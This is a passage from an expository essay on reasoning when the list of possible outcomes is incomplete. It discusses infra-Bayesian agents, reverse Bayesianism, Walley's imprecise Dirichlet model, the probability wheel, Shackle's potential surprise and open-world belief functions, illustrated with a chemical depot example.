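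In both papers, the agent knows the possible observations and the reward function before the first round. Kosoy and Pathak's learner starts out knowing its possible actions, the possible outcomes, the hypotheses, the reward function and the number of rounds. The only thing it doesn't know is which hypothesis is true. The theory therefore deals with a truth outside a Bayesian's hypothesis class, which is a different problem from a truth outside the outcome space.

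### The first experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for small problems with finitely many outcomes. When given a single distribution instead of a set of them, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of real ignorance, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. Arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, perhaps set by an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. At worst, arm 2 pays out with probability 0.4 when arm 1 would have paid out with probability 0.7, so the agent loses 0.3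 a pull relative to arm 1. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5 a pull relative to arm 2. The test somewhat favors infra-Bayesianism, because the Bayesian agents used for comparison had priors concentrated on a single corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to fill one of two boxes based on what it expects the agent to do. The agent made the best choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knew that accuracy and all the payoffs in advance.

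The most informative experiment has the agent choose between two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. In a "safe" world, it doesn't have this risk. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the two worlds and prepares for the worse one, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky.

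| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret is the shortfall against the best policy for the true world. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Such a pull yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, against 0.3 for the other arm, so it adds 9.6 to regret. The median infra-Bayesian agent in a mostly risky setting therefore pulled the trapped arm about once. In a mostly safe setting, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose that arm about 99 times out of 100.

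Infra-Bayesian caution protects against a badly wrong prior but greatly reduces performance when there is little risk. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky setting and much better in the safe one.

The loss of 1,000 was on the agent's list of outcomes from the start, which matters when considering unlisted outcomes. If the risky worlds were removed from the agent's hypotheses, its worst case would cover only safe worlds, and it would learn to prefer the arm that yields 0.7, which is the trap in a risky world.

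### Do histories leave anything out?

In the general theory of infra-Bayesianism, an outcome is an entire history of actions and observations. A defender can argue that this space leaves out nothing that could matter. Suppose the depot's observations include a written report of up to 1,000 characters each day. Every accident that someone could describe in 1,000 characters, including the toxic gas, then appears in some history, even if nobody has imagined it. The owner can enlarge the space in this way without naming any accidents.

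This reply is good as far as observations go. For example, when an unfamiliar kind of object comes into view of Appel and Kosoy's self-driving car, the sensors still produce a reading, and the set of possible readings doesn't have to grow.

The reply fails for the loss. Two years could match in every sensor reading and written report, even though in one of them residue has seeped into the groundwater, where nobody measures anything. The two years then have the same history, but the loss is 0 in the clean year and 5,000 in the polluted one. Any function from histories to losses gives both years the same number, so it is wrong about at least one of them. As with the listed outcomes earlier, the loss depends on a missing variable. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel, writing as Diffractor, describes a space of environments in which two environments count as the same if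 no policy can tell them apart, so a clean depot and a secretly polluted one are a single environment.

Histories are endless, the defender might add, so pollution will often show up eventually, perhaps in a neighbour's well. By then, though, the owner may have spent years choosing the actions that caused it, and some harms never reach the depot's records. The owner could drill a monitoring well, which would put the two years into different histories, but only after thinking of groundwater. The owner could instead give each history the largest loss compatible with it, but that also requires knowing about the 5,000.

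Even when an accident appears in the reports, someone must have specified the loss for that history. A space of 1,000-character reports contains a description of the toxic gas, but not the loss of 1,000 that goes with it. The owner would need a rule that assigns a sensible loss to any text.

Kosoy is aware of the difficulty. In the interview with AXRP, she says that human values are "not necessarily expressible in terms of human inputs and outputs", and she describes a programme for applying infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world. But the regret bounds above all assume a reward that the agent can calculate from its actions and observations.

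### Adding an outcome after a discovery

If no space built in advance is sure to be large enough, the owner can extend it after each discovery. The best-known rule for revising the old probabilities is *reverse Bayesianism*, proposed by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Under this rule, the ratios between the old outcomes' probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a doctor gives two strains of a virus probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, then hears of a third strain and gives it probability 0.5. The first two have to share the remaining 0.5 in the old ratio of 2 to 3, so they get 0.2 and 0.3. In general, if the new outcome gets probability n, every old outcome x goes from p(x) to

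p′(x) = (1 − n) p(x).

The name comes from the reverse step. If the doctor later rules out the third strain, Bayes' rule turns 0.2 and 0.3 back into 0.4 and 0.6.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences between bets. Before the discovery, the doctor is indifferent between winning 3 if the strain is the first and winning 2 if it is the second, because both bets are worth 1.2 on average. Afterwards both are worth 0.6. If hearing about a third strain gives the doctor no reason to prefer either bet, the ratio between the probabilities of the first two strains has to stay the same.

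They also generate the outcome space systematically. In their theory, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. An owner who can service the valves or leave them alone, with three possible results either way, faces 3² = 9 states. Discovering a fourth result raises the number to 4² = 16, an expansion by seven states. Discovering a third act instead, such as covering the yard, raises the original nine to 3³ = 27, because each old state splits into three. This second change is a refinement, in which the three parts of each old state share its probability.

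The rule does not determine n, and neither do the old probabilities.

### Which bounds survive?

We can extend the rule to a credal set C by applying it to every member. If the probability of the new outcome lies between 0 and some limit b, the new set contains every distribution that assigns probability n to the new outcome and (1 − n)p(x) to each old outcome x, for any p in C and any n from 0 to b. Like C, this set is closed and convex.

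Suppose the depot's owner learns about the toxic gas, with its loss of 1,000, and judges its yearly probability to be at most 0.02. The engineer's bounds change as follows.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.0098 to 0.05 |
| Probability of a fire | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.00098 to 0.004 |
| Probability of no leak | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.9902 |
| Probability of a leak, given no toxic gas | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
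| Expected loss | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 20.9 |

The upper probabilities of a leak and a fire stay the same, since the new outcome can only take probability away from them. Their lower probabilities are multiplied by 1 − b. For a negative event such as "no leak", the lower probability stays the same and the upper probability rises, because the event now includes the years of toxic gas.

Only the bounds conditional on the old list stay exactly the same, whatever b is. If the owner has no idea how probable the gas is and lets n range from 0 to 1, the lower probability of a leak falls to 0 and the upper expected loss rises to 1,000. But the probability of a leak given that the year brings no toxic gas is still 0.01 to 0.05.

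The insurer that pays only for leaks and fires still has an upper expected payout of 0.9. The owner's upper expected loss is now 20.9, but almost all of that is 1,000 × 0.02, and neither number came from the old credal set.

### Discoveries that change the ratios

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, entering your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities changes.

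Another example involves a refinement. You are wondering what film the local cinema is showing, and you have considered whether it is in French or German and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. It then strikes you that the difficulty of the language matters too, since you speak neither language well. You know that the cinema's owner is a simple-minded man who probably picks films with simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers. You now think a thriller more likely than before. To put numbers on it, suppose you began with even odds. If you now give simple language probability 0.8, and a thriller probability 0.7 given simple language and 0.4 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller becomes

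0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can divide each story into two steps and apply the rule only to the first. In the first step, you become aware of a new possibility, and the ratios stay the same. In the second, you take account of evidence, such as the character of the cinema's owner, and change the ratios by ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the two steps can be clearly separated. You learned nothing new about the owner. What you already knew about him became relevant only because you thought of language difficulty. The two-step defence also weakens the rule, because almost any change of mind can be split into a change that keeps the ratios and a second one that alters them. Unless we can say independently what belongs in the second step, the rule excludes very little.

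Another response is to restrict the rule to discoveries that are not evidence about the old outcomes. That seems right to me, and the doctor's third strain may well be such a case. But someone has to judge whether a discovery is evidence about the old outcomes, and that judgement draws on knowledge the old probabilities don't contain.

The rule could fail at the depot. The powder gives off gas when rainwater gets into it, so learning about the gas may also make the owner realise that the roof lets in rain. Since wet drums rust, the probability of a leak in a year without toxic gas might now lie between 0.02 and 0.1, and the bounds that had survived unchanged would be wrong too. Applying the rule to every member of a credal set doesn't prevent this, because every member keeps its old ratios. The owner has to ask the engineer for new bounds.

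### From one distribution to a set

The economists Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid study someone who starts with a single distribution, rather than a credal set, and maximises expected utility. In their model, a discovery can leave this person with a set of distributions. The person then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. They may have had good reasons for their old probabilities but have none for giving the new outcome any exact probability.

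The doctor, for example, might say only that the third strain's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6, instead of setting it at 0.5. If the old ratio between the first two strains still holds, the first has a probability between 0.16 and 0.28 and the second between 0.24 and 0.42. Given that the strain is one of these two, their probabilities are still exactly 0.4 and 0.6. A doctor who also doubts the old ratio would need a larger credal set.

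I find this more believable than a rule that requires an exact n on the day of the discovery. But the new set represents ignorance only about a strain the doctor has now heard of.

What the owner can do after a discovery therefore depends on how the discovery comes about. If a chemist inspects the depot and warns about the powder, the owner can raise the upper expected loss from 0.9 to 20.9 and move the powder somewhere dry. If the owner finds out because gas is drifting over the neighbouring houses, he can revise the bounds only after the first loss of 1,000.

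## Can predictions be made independent of the list of categories?

The depot's owner had to ask for new bounds after each discovery because the old ones depended on the old list. If predictions were the same for every list, lengthening the list would not change them. Walley (1996) pursued this idea in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, using a closed bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. He asked how probable it is that the first marble drawn is red, and how probable red is on the next draw after six draws have given blue, green, blue, blue, green and red.

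Walley points out that we may be unable to write down an outcome space here because we don't know which colours are possible. He concludes that predictions should not depend on the outcome space used to describe the draws, a principle he calls *representation invariance*. The probability of red should be the same whether the list is "red" and "any other colour" or a paint manufacturer's full catalogue.

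### How a single prior breaks the principle

Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible composition of the bag as equally probable at the start. If the list has k colours and n draws have produced red n_R times, the probability of red on the next draw is

(n_R + 1) / (n + k).

The rule works as if we had already drawn one marble of each listed colour. After the six draws, it gives red a different probability for each list.

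| List of colours | k | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| Red, any other colour | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Red, blue, green, any other colour | 4 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Light red, dark red, any other colour | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

In the last row, red has two imaginary marbles, one for each shade. Chel Hee Lee recomputed Walley's examples in the programming language R and got the same three numbers. The bag and the draws are the same in every row.

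*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains that most other standard priors, which use different numbers of imaginary marbles, have the same defect. The exception is Haldane's prior, which uses no imaginary marbles. It gives red a probability of 1/6 on every list, but it gives probability 0 to any colour not yet drawn. After a single blue marble is drawn, it gives probability 1 to the next one being blue.

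### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's solution is to keep the imaginary marbles but leave their colours open. His *imprecise Dirichlet model* starts from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over the proportions θ₁, …, θ_k of the colours in the bag. Its density is proportional to

θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × … × θ_k^(st_k − 1).

Here t_i is the expected proportion of colour i before any draws, and the t_i add up to 1. The number s is the strength of the prior, which acts like s imaginary marbles, of which a fraction t_i have colour i. Laplace's rule is the case where s = k and every t_i is 1/k.

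Bayes' rule then adds the real marbles to the imaginary ones. Let A be a colour or a group of colours that has come up n_A times in n draws, and let t_A be the sum of the t_i in A. The probability that the next marble belongs to A is

(n_A + s t_A) / (n + s).

Walley fixes s and uses every possible choice of the t_i at once. The probability is lowest when t_A approaches 0 and highest when t_A approaches 1, so

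- lower probability of A = n_A / (n + s)
- upper probability of A = (n_A + s) / (n + s)

The formula no longer contains the number of colours on the list. Splitting red into light and dark divides n_A and t_A between the two shades, but the two parts of each still add up to its original value.

With s = 2, the six draws give red a probability interval of [0.125, 0.375] and a colour that has not come up an interval of [0, 0.25]. Before the first draw, every colour has [0, 1], as in the vacuous set, but after n draws the intervals have width s/(n + s), so they shrink as draws accumulate. After 600 draws in the same proportions, red is between 0.166 and 0.169, and an unseen colour has an upper probability of 0.003. The model can learn because a fixed s limits the weight of every prior in the set relative to the data.

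### The dispute over s

As *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) points out, the model varies the prior's mean but keeps its strength, s, fixed. The value of s matters most for unseen colours. After six draws, the upper probability of an unseen colour is 0.14 if s is 1, 0.25 if s is 2, and 0.63 if s is 10. We can't determine s from the marbles. Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, describe it as a subjective parameter that reflects how cautious the person is.

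Extreme values of s make the model useless. As s approaches 0, the model turns into Haldane's prior, which rules out anything we haven't yet observed. As s grows without limit, every interval stays at [0, 1] however many marbles we draw. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

Several statisticians who discussed his paper thought those values were not cautious enough. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) summarises the complaint. After a single draw, the lower probability that the next marble has the same colour is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. Both are high for someone who knew nothing about the bag before that draw. A larger s would reduce this probability, but would also slow all later learning.

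### From one model to a system of models

Representation invariance concerns how predictions made with different lists of categories compare. A single credal set uses only one list, so the principle does not apply to it alone. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, therefore study a *predictive system*, which contains a separate model for every finite set of categories. Each model gives lower expectations for the next observation after any record of earlier ones. One of their examples is a person recording the species of each frog they find in the Amazon forest. They assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the observations does not matter.

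They then require the models to agree with each other. Let X be one list and Y another, and let ρ translate each category in X into a category in Y, so that every category in Y has at least one counterpart in X. Several shades in X may become one colour in Y. For any quantity f that depends on the category in Y, and any record x of observations in X, they require

lower expectation of f(ρ(next observation)) given x, using X = lower expectation of f(next observation) given ρ(x), using Y.

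They call this *representation insensitivity*. It lets us merge, rename or swap categories. Swapping makes sense only for someone who has no reason to treat one category differently from another.

This requirement has strong consequences. Take any event that the list makes neither impossible nor certain. Its lower probability can depend only on the number of draws, n, and the number of times the event has occurred, m, so we can write it as φ(n, m). Now suppose the list contains three colours a, b and c, and nobody has drawn a or b. The lower probability of "a or b" is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of a and b. All three equal φ(n, 0), so

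φ(n, 0) ≥ 2φ(n, 0),

which is possible only if φ(n, 0) = 0. An event that has never occurred therefore always has lower probability 0. Before the first draw, every such event has the interval [0, 1], so no single prior can meet the requirement.

The requirement does not guarantee any learning, since a system that answers [0, 1] forever also satisfies it. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur write that learning takes a "leap of faith" beyond exchangeability and representation insensitivity. At the other extreme are Haldane's predictions, which simply repeat the observed frequencies. They are the only predictions that meet the requirement and are precise from the second draw onwards. A mixture of the two extremes gives

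lower expectation of f = w × (average of f in the record) + (1 − w) × (smallest possible value of f),

where the weight w may depend on n. The imprecise Dirichlet model is the mixture with w = n/(n + s).

De Cooman and colleagues prove that this model is exchangeable and representation insensitive. They also prove that, among the mixtures that learn from every draw, it is the only one with a property called *specificity*. Specificity means that if we find out the next marble is red or green, we can ignore the blue marbles drawn so far. With one red and two green marbles left to count, the interval for red is then [1/5, 3/5].

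They left open whether systems outside these mixtures could do the same. In 2015, de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz showed in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities* that infinitely many systems are both representation insensitive and specific. The imprecise Dirichlet model is the most cautious of them only if one adds a further condition on predictions for the next observation.

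*A New Method for Multinomial Inference Using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) satisfies Walley's principles in another way, using a theory that assigns probability to sets of possibilities. Lawrence, Murph and colleagues object that the imprecise Dirichlet model gives lower and upper probability 0 to any exact hypothesis, for example that one sixth of the marbles are red. Anyone who accepts representation invariance therefore still has to choose a model, as well as a value for s.

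A predictive system handles a growing list better than a single credal set does. Suppose someone starts with the list {blue, green, red} and later adds "any other colour". With s = 2, red keeps the interval [0.125, 0.375], because the imaginary marbles could already have been all red or all some other colour. But each model in the system gives its own list probability 1, so a new colour has probability 0 under the short list and [0, 0.25] only once the list includes "any other colour". Walley's model bounds the probability of that category, but someone has to add the category to the list.

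### The probability wheel

Drawing six blue marbles from a bag suggests that it holds few colours, while drawing six marbles of different colours suggests that there are more to come. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives a new colour the probability interval [0, 0.25] in both cases. Every representation-insensitive system must treat the two cases alike, because its bounds for "any other colour" depend only on the number of draws and the fact that no such colour has occurred. These systems also give "orange", if it hasn't been drawn, the same bounds as "any new colour", though orange is only one of the new colours that might turn up.

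People seem to share only one of these misgivings. Smithson and colleagues showed some participants marbles in two colours and others a more varied sample, and found no difference between the groups' estimates for unseen colours. In an experiment with 103 students, however, estimates for "any new color" were clearly higher than those for orange. The students estimated percentages of the bag, not probabilities for the next draw.

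Coolen and Augustin give up representation invariance and use no prior. Their method, *nonparametric predictive inference*, represents the bag as a wheel of fortune on which each colour occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. For each past draw, a line marks where the pointer stopped. The n lines cut the wheel into n slices, and Coolen and Augustin assume the next spin is equally likely to land in any slice.

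The six draws give six slices, each with probability 1/6. Lines of the same colour lie next to each other. The three blue lines enclose two slices, which must be blue, and the two green lines enclose one, which must be green. The other three slices each lie between two lines of different colours. Each of these could belong to either neighbouring colour or contain something new. One or more new colours could fill at most these three slices, so "any new colour" has the probability interval [0, 3/6].

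If n draws have produced k kinds, the probability interval for a new kind is [0, k/n]. Its upper bound rises with the variety of the sample, from 1/n if all the marbles match to 1 if they all differ. The Good–Turing estimate also uses this variety, but it counts only the kinds seen exactly once. Orange by itself gets at most 1/n, because it would be a single segment with no line in it and so must fit inside one slice.

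| Next marble | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | Probability wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| Green | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.167 to 0.5 |
| Red | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.333 |
| Orange | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.167 |
| Any new colour | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |

Red has a lower probability of 0 on the wheel, since a colour seen only once might occupy a segment of almost no width. The wheel does not need a number like s, but it does require the assumption that each colour occupies only one segment. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that without this assumption, every event that is neither impossible nor certain would have the probability interval [0, 1].

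### Red or yellow?

The wheel's answers depend on how someone recorded the data. Suppose the first four marbles are yellow, blue, white and red, and we want the probability that the fifth is red or yellow. Coolen and Augustin compare several ways of recording the same draws, including these:

| Record | Probability wheel | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One red, one yellow, one blue, one white | 0 to 1 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
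| One red, one yellow, two "other" | 0 to 0.75 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| Two "red or yellow", two "other" | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.333 to 0.667 |

The most detailed record gives the widest interval. If all four colours are recorded separately, no slice has to belong to any of them. Recording "red or yellow" as one category puts two lines side by side in a single segment, so the slice between them must be red or yellow.

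Coolen and Augustin defend this dependence as reasonable. A more detailed record contains less information about each category, so more data are needed to reach the same precision, much as a statistical model with more parameters needs more data. They add that once we choose how to record the draws, we should not judge the results as if we still knew the details we left out.

That defence works for someone who has only the coarse record. It is less convincing for someone who has the full record and could get a narrower interval by discarding details. The interval is narrower because of a new assumption, that red and yellow together form one unbroken segment, and discarding details provides no evidence for that assumption.

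At the depot, this makes the prediction depend to a surprising degree on how a clerk files incidents. Suppose there were six different incidents: a cracked valve, a punctured drum, a split hose, an electrical fire, a grass fire and a chemical fire. If the clerk files each under its own name, a new kind of incident gets the interval [0, 1]. If the clerk files them as three leaks and three fires, it gets [0, 1/3]. Part of the difference is legitimate, since a burst pipe would be new under the detailed system but a leak under the coarse one. That reason doesn't apply to the toxic gas, which would be new under both.

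### When observations may be mistaken

Both methods assume that we see the colour of every marble correctly. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) drops that assumption for the imprecise Dirichlet model. Each marble then has a true colour and a recorded colour, which may differ. If any colour can be mistaken for any other, however rarely, the model's lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next marble is truly red stay at 0 and 1 after any number of draws.

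Suppose the only colours are red and blue, s is 2, and the first two marbles both look red. If observation is perfect, the probability interval for red on the next draw is [0.5, 1]. If there is any chance of error, even one in a billion, the interval is [0, 1].

The most extreme priors in the set cause this. Under one such prior, almost all the imaginary marbles are blue. If observation is perfect, a single red marble proves that the bag is not entirely blue, so even this prior must then give red a higher probability. If mistakes are possible, two apparent reds may be better explained as misread blue marbles. For example, with an error rate of 1% and an expected proportion of red of one in a million, the probability of red after two apparent reds is only about 0.0017. More red marbles would eventually overcome this prior, but the set also contains priors that start at one in a billion, one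 in a trillion, and so on without limit. The lower probability of red is therefore 0 after any number of draws.

Most of the priors allow learning from the data. In another of Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani's examples, there are 12 observations of one type and 23 of the other, with an error rate of 20%. On an ordinary plot, the upper probability of the first type appears to be about 0.34. It rises to 1 only at the extreme edge, where the prior expected share of that type in the bag is already above 99.999%.

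We could exclude those priors, for instance by requiring every listed colour to have an expected proportion of at least 1%. Learning would then be possible again, but, as Piatti and colleagues note, we would no longer start from [0, 1]. Predictions would also depend on the list again, because splitting red into light red and dark red would raise red's minimum expected proportion from 1% to 2%.

Another idea is to apply the model to the recorded colours and correct for the errors afterwards, but this can give impossible results. If none of ten marbles looks red and the error rate is 20%, the upper probability that a marble is truly red comes out negative.

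*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that the problem extends beyond Walley's model. If the recorded data have a nonzero probability under every composition of the bag, and that probability varies continuously with the composition, then any quantity that was completely uncertain under a set of priors before the data remains completely uncertain afterwards. In the paper's example, a medical test sometimes gives false positives and false negatives, so someone who starts out completely ignorant of how common the disease is will learn nothing about it, however many people take the test.

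They suggest that statisticians should consider starting from somewhat stronger beliefs, even if this means giving up Walley's requirements for ignorance. That seems right. We do learn from imperfect medical tests, so we have to give up the claim that we started from complete ignorance.

### From new colours to new accidents

The company has records of 10,000 depot-years, 100 of which brought a leak. Suppose another 25 brought a fire and the remaining 9,875 were normal. If next year is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the probability that it brings something new is at most 2/10,002 (about 0.0002) in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, and at most 3/10,000 (0.0003) on the probability wheel. The owner can therefore bound this probability without having thought of toxic gas or groundwater. Neither bound would hold if the valves had aged or the company had begun to store a new powder,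 because next year would then not be exchangeable with the past.

The bound also doesn't describe the new kind of year, so it gives the owner no reason to move the powder somewhere dry.

The loss is a further problem. Under representation insensitivity, a prediction depends only on the values a quantity could take and how often each has occurred. The list of categories no longer matters, but the range of possible losses still does. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the worst case makes all the imaginary years as costly as possible. The recorded losses add up to 100 × 10 + 25 × 100 = 3,500, so if M is the largest possible loss,

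upper expected loss = (3,500 + 2M) / 10,002.

This is 0.37 if M is 100, 0.55 if M is 1,000, 1.35 if M is 5,000, and about 200 if M is a million. As before, the records do not limit M.

Even an owner who knows that M is 5,000 can be badly wrong if the records are wrong. If the groundwater was polluted unnoticed in one in ten of the years recorded as "normal", the true expected loss is about 494 a year, but the model still gives an upper bound of 1.35. If the owner instead allows that any kind of year might have been recorded as any other, Piatti and colleagues' result applies, and the upper expected loss is the full 5,000.

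## How do the proposals for a residual outcome work?

The remaining remedy is to admit that the list of outcomes is incomplete and reserve something for the outcomes it omits. The reserve can be a probability, a degree of surprise, or a shortfall in a total that would normally be 1. In each case, the depot's owner has to know what the reserve stands for and what loss it brings.

### Shackle's residual hypothesis

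The English economist G. L. S. Shackle wrote about decisions that people can't repeat, such as launching a new product. He complained that probability divides a fixed total among the possibilities and therefore needs a complete list of them, which people facing such decisions don't have. He thought they lacked one partly because decisions create new possibilities, as Derbyshire (2026) explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*. A new product provokes responses from competitors that nobody could have listed before the launch. At the depot, sealing the roof to keep rain off the powder might trap fumes that used to escape.

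In 1953 Shackle proposed a *residual hypothesis* to cover every outcome not on the list. He did not think it could make probability adequate, and he called the belief that a residual is enough on its own an "insidious fallacy". Nobody knows how much probability to give the residual. If it gets too little, the probability of outcomes discovered later has to be taken from the listed ones, and a serious danger may then seem negligible merely because the list has grown.

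Shackle therefore replaced probability with *potential surprise*, which is how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. The scale runs from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to some maximum, say 10, for one that seems impossible. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. The owner might give a normal year 0, a leak 2, a fire 5 and the residual outcome 3. After hearing about the toxic gas, the owner gives it its own degree, perhaps 4, without changing the others.

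This is a real benefit for risk analysis, and Derbyshire considers it a key one. But the owner can't multiply a degree of surprise by a loss, so there is no expected loss to set money aside for. In Shackle's theory, people judge an option by its two *focus outcomes*, the good one and the bad one that most hold their attention, given how much is at stake and how surprising each would be. The residual has a degree of surprise but no stated payoff, so it can't be a focus outcome until someone describes what is in it. Until then, an owner who follows Shackle has no reason to prepare for the toxic gas, even though the residual allows for it.

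### Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario

Most risk analysts have kept probability. In 1981 the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined a risk as a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. They imagined a critic who objects that any such list is finite while reality is not, and worries only about the scenarios the analyst hasn't thought of. They responded by adding a category for all "other" scenarios, which makes the list complete by definition. According to Derbyshire, they acknowledged that this doesn't settle how much probability to give the new category.

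Their definition also requires a damage for "other", which is at least as hard to supply. An analyst can use knowledge of fires to estimate the damage from one, but knows only that "other" is none of the listed scenarios.

### A credal set with a residual outcome

With a credal set, one can at least avoid choosing an exact probability for the residual outcome. One adds an outcome r, "something not on the list", and extends the old credal set C as the owner did for the toxic gas. The probability n of r can be anything from 0 to ε, and the listed outcomes share the rest in their old ratios, so the engineer's bounds still hold for years in which a listed outcome occurs. If r causes a loss of M, the expected loss is (1 − n) E_p(L) + nM for each p in C.

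Unlike the toxic gas, r has no description. r is possible only if "normal" means that nothing goes wrong, because if "normal" means "no leak and no fire", the list of outcomes is already complete.

A discovery splits the residual outcome r. When the owner learns about the toxic gas, r becomes "toxic gas" and "something still not on the list", and the two together have probability at most ε. If ε is 0.02 and a chemist gives the gas alone a probability of 0.02, no probability is left for outcomes still not on the list unless the owner raises ε.

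Shackle objected to raising ε, but his objection has less force against a credal set than against a single distribution. As with the toxic gas, the new outcome doesn't change the upper probabilities of a leak and a fire, so an owner who plans for the worst case won't start to see these dangers as negligible.

Ordinary evidence causes more trouble. Suppose the neighbours complain of a strange smell, and such a complaint has probability 0.01 in a year that brings a listed outcome. To apply Bayes' rule, the owner also needs the probability of the complaint in a year that brings something unlisted, and nobody can work that out for an outcome without a description. If it could be as high as 1, the upper probability of r after the complaint is

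0.02 × 1 / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.67.

If the complaint is no more probable under r than under the list, the upper probability stays at 0.02. A cautious owner takes the higher figure, 0.67, and will then treat almost any odd event as a sign that something unlisted may have happened. Perhaps a careful person should react to a strange smell that way, but the 0.67 comes from assuming the worst without knowing anything about r.

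Economists have used a residual outcome to model people who know that they may be unaware of something. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory of reverse Bayesianism in this way. In the extended theory, a person's choices between bets reveal both the probability they give to meeting an outcome they can't yet describe and the utility they attach to it. The residual then has a loss, but that loss reflects the person's attitude to the unknown. Someone who doesn't fear surprises will attach a small loss to r, however harmful the gas turns out to be.

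### Belief on the empty set

Shackle's measure of surprise is closely related to the theory of *belief functions*, which the statistician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. Levi compared the two in a paper arguing that philosophers should take Shackle seriously. A belief function starts from a *mass function* m, which divides a total of 1 among the subsets of Ω instead of among its elements. Mass on {leak, fire} supports "a leak or a fire" without favouring either.

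Shafer required the empty set to have mass 0 because he assumed that one of the listed outcomes was true. Philippe Smets dropped this requirement in his *transferable belief model*. He called Shafer's assumption a closed world and his own an open world, in which m(∅) can be positive because the truth may lie outside Ω.

The mass on the empty set comes from combining evidence. If two independent sources have mass functions m₁ and m₂, the combined mass of a set A is

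m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), where the sum runs over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

When one source supports B and the other supports C, and B and C have no outcome in common, the product of the two masses goes to the empty set.

Suppose the neighbours fall ill one night and three people investigate. The first finds every drum at the depot full and gives mass 0.9 to {normal, fire}, meaning "not a leak". The second finds no scorch marks there and gives mass 0.9 to {normal, leak}. The third, a doctor, examines the neighbours and gives mass 0.9 to {leak, fire}, because something clearly went wrong. Each gives the remaining 0.1 to Ω, in case their evidence is worthless. No listed outcome fits all three findings. The combined masses are as follows.

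| Set | Mass | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.729 | 0 |
| {normal}, {leak} and {fire}, each | 0.081 | 0.299 |
| Each set of two outcomes | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| All three outcomes | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The 0.729 on the empty set is the belief that the true outcome is not on the list. If the owner adds "toxic gas" to Ω and the inspectors restate their findings, "not a leak" becomes {normal, fire, toxic gas}, and the other two findings also gain the new outcome. Only toxic gas is compatible with all three findings, so it receives the 0.729 that had been on the empty set.

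Normalising means setting m(∅) to 0 and dividing every other mass by 1 − m(∅), here 0.271. *Dempster's rule*, the standard way of combining belief functions in a closed world, always normalises. At the depot, this removes the warning given by the large m(∅) and turns strong evidence against all three outcomes into equal support for each.

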